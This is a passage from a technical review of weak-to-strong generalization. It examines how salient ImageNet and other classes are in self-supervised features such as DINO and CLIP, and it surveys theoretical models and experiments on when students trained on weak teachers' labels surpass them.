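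The correlation covers only labelings that HUME produced, which are a tiny and unrepresentative share of all the ways to sort the images. Gadetsky and Brbić acknowledge that a single network can learn labelings that mean nothing to people and generalize well on them, which is why they use two networks. Human classes are therefore not the only salient labelings in any one network's features, though they may be among the few that different networks share.

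TURTLE, a successor to HUME, looks for labelings whose classes a linear classifier can separate with the widest possible margin. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024) reports 72.9% on ImageNet when TURTLE combines DINOv2 with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Captions often name the objects shown, so that figure is weak evidence about pretraining without labels. TURTLE reaches 69.1% with DINOv2 alone, according to the comparison by Baydar and Akbas. A linear probe trained on correct labels gets 86.2% from the same features.

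Users help all these methods by specifying the number of classes, and most of the methods favor classes of equal size, which also helps on ImageNet. Specifying the number may not always be necessary. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), a clustering program that wasn't given the number found 33 groups among 30 species of birds and 37 among 30 species of mammals, but it found 47 and 57 when the features were compressed differently.

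### Are these classes more salient than other labelings?

Showing that ImageNet's classes are unusually salient requires comparing them with other ways of sorting the same photographs, because high accuracy alone isn't enough. Gadetsky and colleagues made this comparison on four subsets of ImageNet that have two sets of human labels, ImageNet's own narrow classes and a smaller number of broad ones. They told TURTLE only how many classes to find.

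| Subset | Number of broad classes | Accuracy on broad classes | Number of narrow classes | Accuracy on narrow classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENTITY-13 | 13 | 73.1% | 260 | 85.5% |
| ENTITY-30 | 30 | 79.5% | 240 | 82.4% |
| NONLIVING-26 | 26 | 76.9% | 104 | 78.9% |
| LIVING-17 | 17 | 96.0% | 68 | 87.0% |

In three of the four subsets, TURTLE recovered the narrow classes more accurately than the broad ones, by more than 12 points in ENTITY-13, even though having fewer classes should make the broad task easier. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that this is because members of a broad class often look too different from each other. The exception is the subset of living things, where members of a broad class presumably look more alike.

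Baydar and Akbas found a similar pattern using only DINOv2. The makers of CIFAR-100 grouped its 100 narrow classes into 20 broad ones, such as outdoor scenes, which includes clouds, forests, mountains and the sea. Baydar and Akbas's method recovered the narrow classes with 88.1% accuracy and the broad ones with 74.2%. In a separate test, they told the clustering program which training images shared a broad class, and its accuracy rose from 70.6% to 97.1%. The broad classes are evidently decodable from the features, but much less salient than the narrow ones.

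Counting is harder still. One of the 26 datasets in the TURTLE study consists of computer-generated scenes labeled with the number of objects, which takes eight possible values, so guessing would score about 12.5%. A linear probe on DINOv2 reached 52.0%, while TURTLE reached only about 25%, even with CLIP's features added. This is likely because DINO trains the network to produce the same output for a small crop as for the whole scene, even though the crop generally contains fewer objects.

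Across all 26 datasets, though, TURTLE's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with that of a linear probe when both used CLIP features. Labelings that are easy to decode with labels thus tend to be salient enough to recover without them, with some exceptions, and ImageNet's classes are both easy to decode and salient.

These comparisons support the second premise of the salience argument, at least for the few alternative labelings that have been tried, all of which had some meaning for people. The landmark experiment also shows that other concepts can become highly salient if the pretraining images suit them.

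### Do the classes stay salient when the images come from elsewhere?

The original DINO learned from ImageNet itself, so it can't show whether ImageNet's classes would stand out to a network pretrained on something else. DINOv2 doesn't settle the question either, because ImageNet influenced the selection of its 142 million training images. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) reports that DINOv2's makers started with images from curated collections, including a larger version of ImageNet, and searched about 1.2 billion web images for ones that looked similar.

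Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) provide a much better test in *DINOv3*. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and compared four ways of choosing training data. The first used the images without further selection. The second grouped them by visual similarity and sampled evenly across the groups. The third retrieved images similar to those in chosen datasets, as for DINOv2. The fourth, used for DINOv3 itself, combined the second and third methods and added existing datasets, including ImageNet. The team trained a model on each and tested it on ImageNet.

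| Training images | Nearest-neighbor accuracy | Linear probe accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 80.1% | 84.8% | 4.7 points |
| Evenly sampled groups | 79.4% | 85.4% | 6.0 points |
| Similar to chosen datasets | 84.0% | 86.7% | 2.7 points |
| DINOv3's mixture | 84.6% | 87.2% | 2.6 points |

Even with raw images, nearest-neighbor accuracy was higher than the 77.4% achieved by the ViT-B/8 that Burns and colleagues used. This shows that ImageNet's classes can be very salient even when no one selects the pretraining images to match them. It doesn't show that raw photographs are as good as ImageNet's, because a newer training recipe and far more images contributed to the higher accuracy.

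Image selection still makes a difference. Moving from raw images to DINOv3's mixture raised nearest-neighbor accuracy by 4.5 points and probe accuracy by 2.4. Choosing images that resemble standard datasets therefore seems to affect how prominent the classes are more than whether a probe can find them. Sampling evenly across groups had no such effect, and nearest-neighbor accuracy fell slightly, so the gains came from similarity to the chosen datasets rather than from variety.

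Image selection matters much more for other labelings. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal species, accuracy rose from 70.1% with raw images to 87.0% with DINOv3's mixture, and the score for finding Paris landmarks rose from 63.3 to 85.9. People probably post many pictures of dogs and cups on Instagram, but far fewer of any particular beetle species.

Lao reports a larger role for the images. In his comparison of DINO-family models, ImageNet accuracy rises with more object-centered training data and drops when the data include more generic images. He attributes the drop to a mismatch between generic images and a training method that assumes each picture has one main subject. The two findings are compatible because raw Instagram images are not generic in this sense. Someone chose a subject for each photo, usually pointed the camera straight at it, and decided the result was worth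 posting. Lao makes the same point about image searches, where tigers appear mostly in the center of the frame and in standard poses. Security camera footage would be a stricter test because nobody frames each image around a subject.

Current models still use ImageNet. Siméoni and colleagues filled 10% of DINOv3's training batches entirely with ImageNet photographs to improve performance, even though they describe self-supervised features as free of bias toward any specific task.

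If someone repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with features learned from raw Instagram images, the student would probably still outperform AlexNet, because the classes would be at least as easy to find as they were in 2023. A teacher that labeled the same photographs by the number of objects in them would be a harder test, because neither DINO's training method nor the usual choice of photographs makes that number stand out.

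## Why would a student gain less when the concept is not salient?

EleutherAI proposed a Bayesian interpretation in which pretraining gives the true concept a higher prior probability than the rule the teacher actually follows, and the teacher's labels gradually offset this advantage. The advantage is smaller for a less salient concept, so fewer labels are enough to make the teacher's rule more probable.

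### How many labels does a head start survive?

An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose the teacher's rule matches 95% of the teacher's labels, the rest being random slips, and the true concept matches 80%. The average difference between the log-probabilities that the two rules give to a label is

$$\big(0.95\ln 0.95 + 0.05\ln 0.05\big) - \big(0.80\ln 0.80 + 0.20\ln 0.20\big) \approx 0.30.$$

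The unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each label therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the teacher's rule by about 1.35 on average.

Suppose pretraining favors the true concept over the teacher's rule by 30 nats, or odds of about ten trillion to one. It takes about 100 labels to cancel that advantage, but only about 10 to cancel an advantage of 3 nats, or about 20 to one. Until the advantage is canceled, the student answers correctly where the teacher errs. After that, the student copies the teacher's errors and the gain disappears.

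Taken literally, the example predicts more copying than the ImageNet experiment found. At 0.30 nats each, AlexNet's 40,000 labels would cancel any head start below 12,000 nats, yet both students stayed more accurate than AlexNet. This is probably because AlexNet's mistakes don't follow one compact rule. Describing them in terms of DINO's features might take thousands of separate details, each needing its own evidence. A linear probe probably can't express some of these details at all, which amounts to giving AlexNet's exact rule a prior probability of zero, and no number of labels can raise it.

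The length of training matters too. Each update moves the student further from its pretrained state and closer to the teacher's labels, so stopping early has much the same effect as a stronger prior. Burns and colleagues found that on some tasks the student's true accuracy began to fall before training ended, as the student fitted the teacher's errors. EleutherAI chose when to stop by checking its students against held-out labels from the teacher. This method requires no correct answers, but it selects for agreement with the teacher, so training may run too long.

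EleutherAI's students beat their teachers on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. The team then tried to make the students rely more on what they already knew. In one test, a trained student relabeled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. In another, the team used a probe to find and drop the 10% of examples where the teacher's label looked most doubtful. This worked worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. It adds that endless relabeling would probably lead a student to whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

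### A model with one dominant direction

The Bayesian reading doesn't say where the head start comes from or how large it is. Yao and colleagues built a mathematical model in which pretraining supplies it. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. The inputs vary equally in every direction except one, $v$, along which their variance is $1+\lambda$ instead of 1. The correct answer depends on where the input lies along a possibly different direction, $v_*$, through some function $f$:

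$$y = f(v_* \cdot x), \qquad \rho = |v \cdot v_*|.$$

Both directions have length 1. The alignment coefficient $\rho$ is 1 if the dominant direction is the one that determines the answer, and 0 if the two are perpendicular. Salience here depends on both $\lambda$, which measures how much the dominant direction stands out, and $\rho$, which measures how well it matches the concept. In simulations, students with $\rho = 0.1$ failed even when $\lambda$ was large, and students with $\lambda = 0.05$ failed at any $\rho$.

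The teacher and the student use the same function $f$, but each has its own direction, $v_{\text{weak}}$ for the teacher and $w$ for the student. Pretraining finds the direction in which unlabeled inputs vary most, and $w$ starts as that direction. Unlabeled inputs don't determine which end of it is positive, so the teacher's labels are used to decide that first, much as AlexNet's labels may have named DINO's groups. The student then trains on one example at a time, adjusting $w$ to agree better with the teacher.

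This warm start matters because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given target. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is about 0.01. Yao and colleagues also choose a function with no overall linear or quadratic trend, such as $f(z) = z^3 - 3z$, so a nearly perpendicular student gets almost no information about the target's direction. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that such a student makes essentially no progress, even on correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to $d$.

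Nearer the target, things change. There is a region around $v_*$, containing every $w$ with $w \cdot v_* \ge \tau$, in which

$$\nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w) \cdot (w - v_*) \;\ge\; \mu\,\|w - v_*\|^2 - \phi\,\|w - v_*\|.$$

$L_{\text{weak}}$ is the student's average disagreement with the teacher. The left side is positive when reducing that disagreement also moves the student toward the truth. The constant $\mu$ reflects how steeply the true error rises away from $v_*$, and $\phi$ limits how much the teacher's bias can distort the direction of training. When the student is more than $\phi/\mu$ from the truth, the right side is positive, so training on faulty labels still moves the student toward the truth. Within that distance, the teacher's bias can cancel this effect, and progress stalls.

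To start inside the region, the student needs enough alignment:

$$\rho \ge (\tau + \epsilon_0)\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\lambda^2 + 1}{\alpha\lambda^2 - 1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per dimension and $\epsilon_0$ is a small margin. The square root is there because pretraining finds the dominant direction only approximately. If $\tau = 0.7$ and $\alpha\lambda^2 = 9$, for instance, $\rho$ has to be at least about 0.78. The teacher's bias must also satisfy $\phi \le \mu\sqrt{(1-\tau)/2}$. This allows a bias of up to $0.39\mu$ when $\tau = 0.7$ but only $0.1\mu$ when $\tau = 0.98$. A difficult concept, with a narrow region around it, thus needs both a closer match with pretraining and a less biased teacher.

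Alignment works like a threshold in this theory, determining whether the student starts inside the region. After long training, the bound on the student's squared distance from the truth approaches $7\delta G/\mu + 2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where $\delta$ sets the step size and $G$ the noise in the updates. The alignment coefficient does not appear in this limit. The theorem also doesn't compare the student's distance with the teacher's, so it doesn't prove by itself that the student ends up closer to the truth than the teacher.

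The region covered by Yao and colleagues' proof is also tiny. For three example functions, it extends between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the target, so even the widest region requires an overlap above 0.99. Their simulations suggest the real region extends to about 50 degrees, or an overlap of roughly 0.6.

The main simulation of training over time used 200 dimensions and a teacher whose overlap with the truth was 0.5. A student that started with an overlap of 0.1 never beat the teacher. Students that started at 0.7 or more beat it and then leveled off, but with further training their error slowly rose back toward the teacher's level. This is the overfitting that early stopping is meant to prevent.

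However, the successful students started with an overlap of 0.7, compared with the teacher's 0.5, so they were closer to the truth than their teacher before they saw any labels. The simulation mainly shows that good pretraining can beat a mediocre teacher. It is weaker evidence that learning from a teacher's faulty labels can make a student more accurate than the teacher.

A less prominent simulation tests that better. One student, with an alignment of 0.4, started out worse than the teacher but overtook it when the learning rate (the size of each update) was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At much lower rates the students hardly changed, and above about 0.01 all of them failed, including the best aligned. So even in this simple model, how much alignment a student needs depends on how it trains.

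### Evidence from pretraining snapshots

Yao and colleagues tested real language models, using 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. After one pass through 4,000 examples labeled by a smaller teacher model, the student had to judge which of two chatbot replies was more helpful or more harmless. Students trained from roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat the teacher. Accuracy rose with later snapshots, then leveled off with some fluctuation.

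The table shows how closely the students' accuracy followed that of linear probes trained on correct labels. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line relationship accounts for. The last column uses the model's ordinary evaluation loss instead of probe accuracy.

| Model | Task | $R^2$ with probe accuracy | $R^2$ with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
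| Pythia | Helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo | Harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo | Helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was a better predictor than the general measure in three of the four cases, by a wide margin for Pythia on harmlessness. The two predicted equally well for OLMo on helpfulness. The probe comparison covers only the first 50 snapshots, which makes it even harder to separate the concept's emergence from general improvement.

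Yao and colleagues report accuracy from a linear layer trained on top of the frozen model, so the student is much like the probe it is compared with, except that its labels come from the teacher. If an early snapshot's features don't represent the concept linearly, neither classifier can learn it, however good the labels are. The early failures may therefore show only that the concept was not yet linearly decodable. A sharper test of salience would compare snapshots that do equally well with plenty of correct labels but differ in how many labels they need.

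### When pretraining narrows the search

Yao and colleagues start the student at a particular direction. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume less helpful pretraining, which roughly determines where the student searches but not what it finds. They try to explain how training on weak labels could make a concept more salient, as it seems to have done when Burns and colleagues finetuned language models.

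In their model, the student learns to score chatbot replies. The true score is a sum of several parts, such as different qualities of a reply, and each part depends on one direction in a $d$-dimensional space. For each part, pretraining has narrowed the search to an $s$-dimensional subspace that contains the right direction. To learn a part, the student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in that part's subspace, and a teacher that specializes in that part labels them.

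Up to logarithmic factors, the number of labels the student needs grows as $s^{3/2}$ and doesn't depend on $d$, so a subspace twice as large takes about 2.8 times as many labels. Salience is a matter of degree here, because the student needs more labels when pretraining has located the concept less precisely. The proof also requires the teacher's error to be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{s}$, so a subspace four times as large needs a teacher with half the error as well as more labels.

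Awano and Suzuki tested this on synthetic data with $d = 1{,}024$ and $s = 128$. After 10,000 steps, the neurons that started in favorable positions had an overlap of about 0.95 with the target direction, and the neurons for a different task had barely changed. Standard finetuning on correct labels had not finished after 20 million steps and had pulled the other task's neurons toward the target. However, the comparison is uneven because the standard method drew its inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, and the speedup comes largely from choosing the right inputs.

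The theory also doesn't guarantee that the student will have a smaller error than the teacher, only that it can find the target direction. Awano and Suzuki count the student as surpassing its teacher because it keeps its other abilities, which the specialized teacher never had. Their result is therefore better support for the claim that less salient concepts need more labels than for the claim that they yield smaller gains.

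### Do the teacher and student need different features?

A student might also gain because it uses different features from its teacher. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognizing a car's brand. The teacher relies on the car's complicated design, and the student on its simple logo. The teacher's mistakes about designs have little to do with the logos, so they act as random noise that the student can average out over many cars.

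Their theory counts the directions in each model's features that the task requires, a number called the intrinsic dimension. Let this be $d_w$ for the weak teacher and $d_s$ for the strong student, and let $d_{s\wedge w}$ measure the overlap between the two sets of directions. The teacher learns from $n$ noisy labels and then labels $N$ examples for the student. The error that the noise causes in the teacher is proportional to $d_w/n$. For the student it is proportional to

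$$\frac{d_{s\wedge w}}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w - d_{s\wedge w}}{n}.$$

The student inherits all of the teacher's error where their features overlap and shrinks it by a factor of $d_s/N$ elsewhere. The following figures are illustrative and use $d_w = 100$.

| Student's dimension | Overlap | Student's error with 1,000 weak labels | Student's error with 10,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
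| 20 | 5 | 7% of the teacher's | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 15% | 6% |
| 20 | 20 | 22% | 20% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

A low intrinsic dimension resembles salience, since a concept that takes up few directions needs few labels. In the first two rows, a less compact concept doubles the student's error with 1,000 labels but hardly changes it with 10,000. Extra labels barely help with overlap, where the student relies on the same features as the teacher.

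This differs from the Bayesian example, where extra labels destroyed the gain, because the effect of extra labels depends on whether the student can represent the teacher's mistakes. With more labels, the student learns to copy the mistakes it can represent but gets better at ignoring those that lie outside its features. Dong and colleagues consider only mistakes caused by noise in the teacher's own training labels, and they assume that both models could represent the task well. Their formula doesn't cover a teacher that is consistently wrong about something. Experiments that vary the pattern of the teacher's errors are more directly relevant to that case.

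A student can also outperform its teacher when both have identical features. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) find this even when both use the same training rule and train to the end without early stopping, provided that the number of weak labels falls in the right range. With fewer labels than features, the student can't reproduce the teacher exactly, and what it loses may be mostly noise, depending on how strength is distributed across the features. It loses the concept as well if there are too few labels, and it inherits the teacher's noise if there are too many. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

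### Can a student gain without any pretraining?

Salience as described so far comes from pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that students without any pretraining can also beat their teachers, which makes it harder to argue that salience is necessary.

Their networks have two layers. The first has fixed random weights, and only the second is trained. The student's first layer has many more units than the teacher's. The teacher learns from unlimited correct data, so only its size limits its accuracy. The student learns from the teacher's answers, and its training is stopped early. In one simulation, the teachers had between 16 and 256 units, the student had 16,384, and the correct answer was a linear function of the input. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the results fit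 the curve $L_{\text{student}} = 1.18\,L_{\text{teacher}}^{1.85}$. A teacher with an error of 0.2 would produce a student with an error of about 0.06.

The explanation lies in the order in which a network learns. Training a very wide student for time $t$ gives

$$f_t = \sum_k \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right)\langle f_{\text{teacher}}, e_k\rangle\, e_k.$$

The $e_k$ are basic patterns that the student can combine into an answer, $\langle f_{\text{teacher}}, e_k\rangle$ is the amount of each pattern in the teacher's answers, and $\lambda_k$ is the speed at which the student learns it. (This $\lambda_k$ is unrelated to the $\lambda$ of Yao and colleagues.) Suppose one pattern has a speed of 1 and another 0.01. At $t = 5$ the student has copied 99% of the first but only 5% of the second. If the truth consists of fast patterns and the teacher's mistakes consist of slow ones, stopping training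 at that point leaves out most of the mistakes.

If the truth were a pattern the student learns slowly, the student would have to train for longer. By then it would also have learned every faster pattern, including any mistakes the teacher had made in those patterns. The proof therefore assumes that the correct answer lies entirely within the patterns the student learns fastest. Networks like these learn simple functions faster than intricate ones, even with random weights.

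The result therefore shows that a student can beat its teacher without pretraining. It doesn't refute the claim that the concept has to be salient, because a network's design can make some functions salient before it has seen any data. Yao and colleagues accept that students can gain without pretraining in such settings, but argue that pretraining makes the gain reliable in language models. Their impossibility result covers functions with no simple trend, learned from a limited number of examples, so it doesn't rule out a student that learns a linear function from unlimited data.

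In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) work out how long targets of different complexity take to learn. They measure complexity by degree, which is higher for patterns that vary more rapidly across the inputs. In $d$ dimensions, a pattern of degree 4 takes about $d^2$ times as long to learn as one of degree 2. The teacher's errors concentrate around the highest degree it is large enough to represent. The student gains if training stops after it has learned the target but before it learns those errors.

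This complicates the first premise of the salience argument, that a student's gain depends on how salient the concept is. For a target of a single degree, the best possible student error is roughly the square of the teacher's error, whatever the degree. A concept the student learns slowly can therefore bring as large a gain as one it learns quickly, if the teacher is equally accurate on both and training stops after the student learns the concept but before it learns the teacher's errors. However, the same teacher is less accurate on a more complex target, and the window for stopping is narrower.

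It is hard in practice to know when to stop training the student. Medvedev and colleagues chose the best stopping point in their simulations by measuring the student's true error, which requires correct answers. A mixed target may not have one stopping time that works well for all its parts. Oliveira and Paquette describe a target that is mostly of degree 2 with a small part of degree 4. With a large enough teacher, the student still improves, but by less than it could on either part alone, because by the time it has learned the small part, it has begun to copy the teacher's errors on the main one. With a smaller teacher that can't represent the small part, no stopping time improves the error by more than a constant factor. These results rely on an approximation that closely matches simulations but that Oliveira and Paquette have not proved for these networks.

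Salience also can't fully make up for a poor teacher. Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least three-quarters of the square of the teacher's error, even if the student has excellent pretrained features. Their more exact formula implies that a teacher with an error of 0.9 can't produce a student with an error below about 0.65. This limit applies to squared error and is less severe for classification. A student whose answers had the right sign but were only a fifth of the right size would have an error of 0.64, but would still classify every example correctly.

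The limit also assumes that the student's final layer starts from zero. A student whose final layer starts with pretrained weights already has an approximate answer and can beat its teacher by any margin. Medvedev and colleagues compare this student to a Chinese speaker learning to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names from a teacher who doesn't speak the language. The best-aligned students in the simulations of Yao and colleagues also started with an approximate answer. A student with good features but a new final layer still has to learn the answer from the teacher's labels.

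## Does the student's advantage shrink on fine-grained and specialist images?

If a student's gain depends on salience, it should be smaller for classes that stand out less than ImageNet's. One test is fine-grained classification, which means telling apart members of the same broad class, such as species of sparrow or versions of an aircraft. Another is specialist images, such as tissue slides and satellite photographs, because pretraining on ordinary photographs includes few pictures like them.

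DINO's training method gives some reason to expect trouble with fine-grained classes. Two species of sparrow might differ only in a stripe above the eye. Many crops of a sparrow leave out the eye, so the stripe helps little in matching one crop to another, and a network can match crops fairly well while giving all sparrows similar features. Telling the species apart could then take many more labels. By the earlier formula for colored digits, a feature half as large needs about 16 times as many.

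Still, ImageNet includes more than 100 breeds of dog, and clustering usually recovered narrow classes more accurately than broad ones. A fine distinction can be salient if the pretraining photographs contain enough examples of each class.

### AlexNet and DINO on specialist images

Jeon and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They kept AlexNet as the teacher and a probe on DINO ViT-B/8 features as the student, and added three specialist image datasets. iWildCam contains automatic-camera photos of wild animals, labeled by species. Camelyon17 contains image patches of lymph-node tissue, labeled by whether they show a tumor. FMoW contains satellite images, labeled by land or building use.

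| Images | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 11.9 points | 61% |
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.9 points | 3% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.5 points | −1% |

These PGRs are calculated from the average accuracies. The paper's own figures for the three specialist collections differ slightly (4%, 2% and −1%), presumably because they are averages of the PGRs from ten separate runs.

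The gain is much smaller on all three collections than on ImageNet, and on FMoW the student did slightly worse than its teacher. The gains on the other two are also uncertain, because neither is large compared with the variation between AlexNet teachers trained with different random seeds (a standard deviation of 6.6 points on iWildCam and 5.2 on Camelyon17).

On iWildCam and Camelyon17, a probe trained on the same features with correct labels reached 94.8% and 97.9%. The features therefore clearly contain what the student needed, and missing information can't explain its results. These ceilings may be somewhat inflated, because Jeon and colleagues split the images at random, so a probe could train on images from the same cameras and hospitals it was tested on. FMoW is less clear, since its ceiling is below 60%.

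But the specialist tests also involved distribution shift, where a model has to work on data unlike its training data. Jeon and colleagues were studying this shift, so on the three specialist collections they trained each teacher on images from one set of cameras, hospitals or dates and had it label images from another. They did not do this on ImageNet. They also did not run the specialist tests without the shift, so we can't tell from the table how much of the drop comes from the concepts being less salient.

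### How much damage can a shift do by itself?

Another of their experiments kept ImageNet's classes and changed only the quality of the pictures. It used ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to ImageNet photographs. The teacher, an AlexNet trained on clean pictures, labeled the corrupted ones for a probe on DINO ResNet-50 features.

| Pictures | Teacher | Ceiling | PGR | Approximate gain |
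|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.3% | 64.0% | 74% | 5.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 42.7% | 58.6% | 40% | 6.3 points |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 37.7% | 53.0% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.2% | 52.0% | 3% | 1.1 points |
| Glass blur | 10.7% | 30.9% | −9% | −1.8 points |

Averaged over this test and a similar one with retrained AlexNets, the student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19 corruptions. A shift can therefore eliminate the gain even when the classes stay the same. The contrast row is the clearest example, because the probe could still reach 52% with correct labels, while AlexNet's accuracy had fallen to 9%. Corruption probably makes the classes less salient too, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the shift. But it shows that a drop like the one on iWildCam doesn't require an unusually obscure concept.

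A mismatch between the teacher's and student's data can also matter when both contain the same kind of images. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) found that gains tend to shrink when the share of unusual cases in the student's images differs from the share in the teacher's training data. In their theory, the loss grows with the square of that difference.

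The specialist teachers may simply have been too inaccurate. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, found some support for this on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They retrained AlexNet's final layer for different lengths of time to produce teachers of varying accuracy, and a DINO student's PGR fell steadily as the teacher got worse. Camelyon17's teacher is weaker than its accuracy suggests, since guessing would get about half of the tumor labels right.

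A teacher's low accuracy doesn't by itself prevent a large gain, though. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-Based Classification* paired CLIP, the network trained on images and captions, with several teachers on clip-art pictures of everyday objects. A teacher with 51.3% accuracy produced a student with 65.9%, a gain of 14.6 points. A teacher with 69.5% accuracy produced a gain of only 2.1 points, because it left less room for improvement. All of these teachers had trained on clip art, so the type of mistake may matter more than the number. A teacher given images from an unfamiliar camera might mislabel one species the same way every time, which a student can't average out.

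Better labels bring larger gains from the same features. Jeon and colleagues' RAVEN method combines several teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each one. With seven AlexNet teachers, the iWildCam student reached 55.5%, and its gain over the average teacher rose from 3.0 points to 11.6. FMoW went from a small loss to a gain of 5.7 points, also with seven teachers, and the Camelyon17 gain rose to 6.6 points with five. Some of this improvement comes from the teachers being more accurate together than separately. But the student's features never changed, so they can't have been what held the gains near zero.

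Another comparison by Jeon and colleagues suggests the same thing. When the teacher was SqueezeNet, a small network, replacing a small DINO student with a much larger DINOv2 student left the average PGR at about 14%. When the teacher was the more accurate ResNet-18, the same change raised the average from 20% to 27%. Stronger features seem to help only when the teacher's labels are accurate enough.

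### Species without a change of camera

A better test of fine-grained classes would leave out the shift. In *Vision Superalignment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the same type of student on ImageNet and on the plant and animal species of iNaturalist. The student was a vision transformer pretrained with MAE, which fills in hidden image patches. They retrained all its layers instead of training a probe. The table shows the results when the student learned only from the teacher's labels, using their own training method.

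| Images | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 82.5% | 83.5% | 2.2 points | 68% |
| iNaturalist | 67.4% | 72.0% | 75.3% | 4.6 points | 58% |

The student gained about twice as much on species as on ImageNet, even though its PGR was lower. The pattern doesn't depend on the new method, since ordinary distillation, where the student imitates the teacher's class probabilities, gained 2.0 points on ImageNet and 4.2 on iNaturalist. The iNaturalist teacher left more room for improvement, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, this is the only one of these comparisons that tests species recognition without a deliberate shift, and the gain was not smaller.

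It isn't a clean test of salience either. MAE's features did badly in the clustering experiments described earlier, so the classes may not have been very salient in them before retraining, even on ImageNet. Retraining every layer may have made the classes more salient, as it seems to have done in the language models of Burns and colleagues. The teachers also appear to have labeled images from their own training sets. If so, their labels were more accurate than the test scores in the table suggest, and the students' job was easier than in the AlexNet experiment.

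Guo and colleagues even found gains in students with no pretraining. On CIFAR-100, five such students were distilled from smaller networks and scored 3.8 to 6.5 points higher than their teachers. Accurate labels on familiar training images could explain some of this too. Still, a gain on a set of images isn't by itself evidence that pretraining had made the classes salient.

### What happens when only the style changes?

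DomainNet covers 345 classes of everyday objects in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles from an online drawing game. Some of the pictures are very unlike ordinary photographs, though the classes aren't fine-grained. In the CLIP study, each teacher labeled images in the same style it had trained on. The table shows the results for a linear probe on CLIP features, trained on the teacher's class probabilities.

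| Style | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 85.1% | 83.7% | 85.3% | −1.4 points | −600% |
| Paintings | 67.9% | 68.3% | 72.2% | 0.4 points | 9% |
| Clip art | 67.2% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 3.5 points | 50% |
| Sketches | 52.3% | 59.9% | 66.6% | 7.6 points | 53% |
| Doodles | 46.7% | 48.2% | 49.9% | 1.5 points | 45% |
| Infographics | 31.7% | 35.8% | 50.8% | 4.1 points | 21% |

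The student gained most on sketches and lost accuracy on photographs, so its gains did not simply follow how well the pictures suited its pretraining. Room for improvement seems to matter more. The photograph teacher was already within a quarter of a point of the ceiling, perhaps because it had learned from about 121,000 correct labels, while the ceiling model had at most about 42,000.

The training method also made a large difference. A probe trained on the teacher's single best guess for each picture, instead of its full probabilities, scored below the teacher in every style except sketches. On OfficeHome, a smaller collection of household and office objects in four styles, a probe trained on the probabilities gained 9 to 11 points in every style.

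The study's own method, class prototype learning, starts each class's weights from CLIP's encoding of the words "a photo of a" followed by the class name, then adjusts them using the teacher's labels. The student therefore begins with an approximate answer for each class. This raised its accuracy from 35.8% to 46.1% on infographics and from 59.9% to 64.0% on sketches. Doodles were the one style where it didn't help, and according to the study, CLIP is also poor at recognizing doodles from class names alone. The method thus helped where CLIP could already recognize the classes without labels, which is consistent with the salience argument. However, the evidence covers only six styles, and the method also compares features slightly differently from a probe.

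### Small gaps make PGR unreliable

The PGR of −600% for photographs is calculated correctly. The gap between teacher and ceiling was only 0.24 points, or about one picture in 400, and the student scored below the teacher by six times that much. With prototype learning, the student beat the teacher by 0.31 points, which gave a PGR of 129%. A difference of less than two points in accuracy between the two students therefore produced a difference of more than 700 percentage points in PGR.

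Less extreme cases are more likely to mislead, because nothing about the number looks wrong. Suppose AlexNet teaches a student at its usual 56.6%, the student reaches 59%, and the ceiling is 60%. The PGR is

$$\frac{59 - 56.6}{60 - 56.6} = \frac{2.4}{3.4} \approx 71\%.$$

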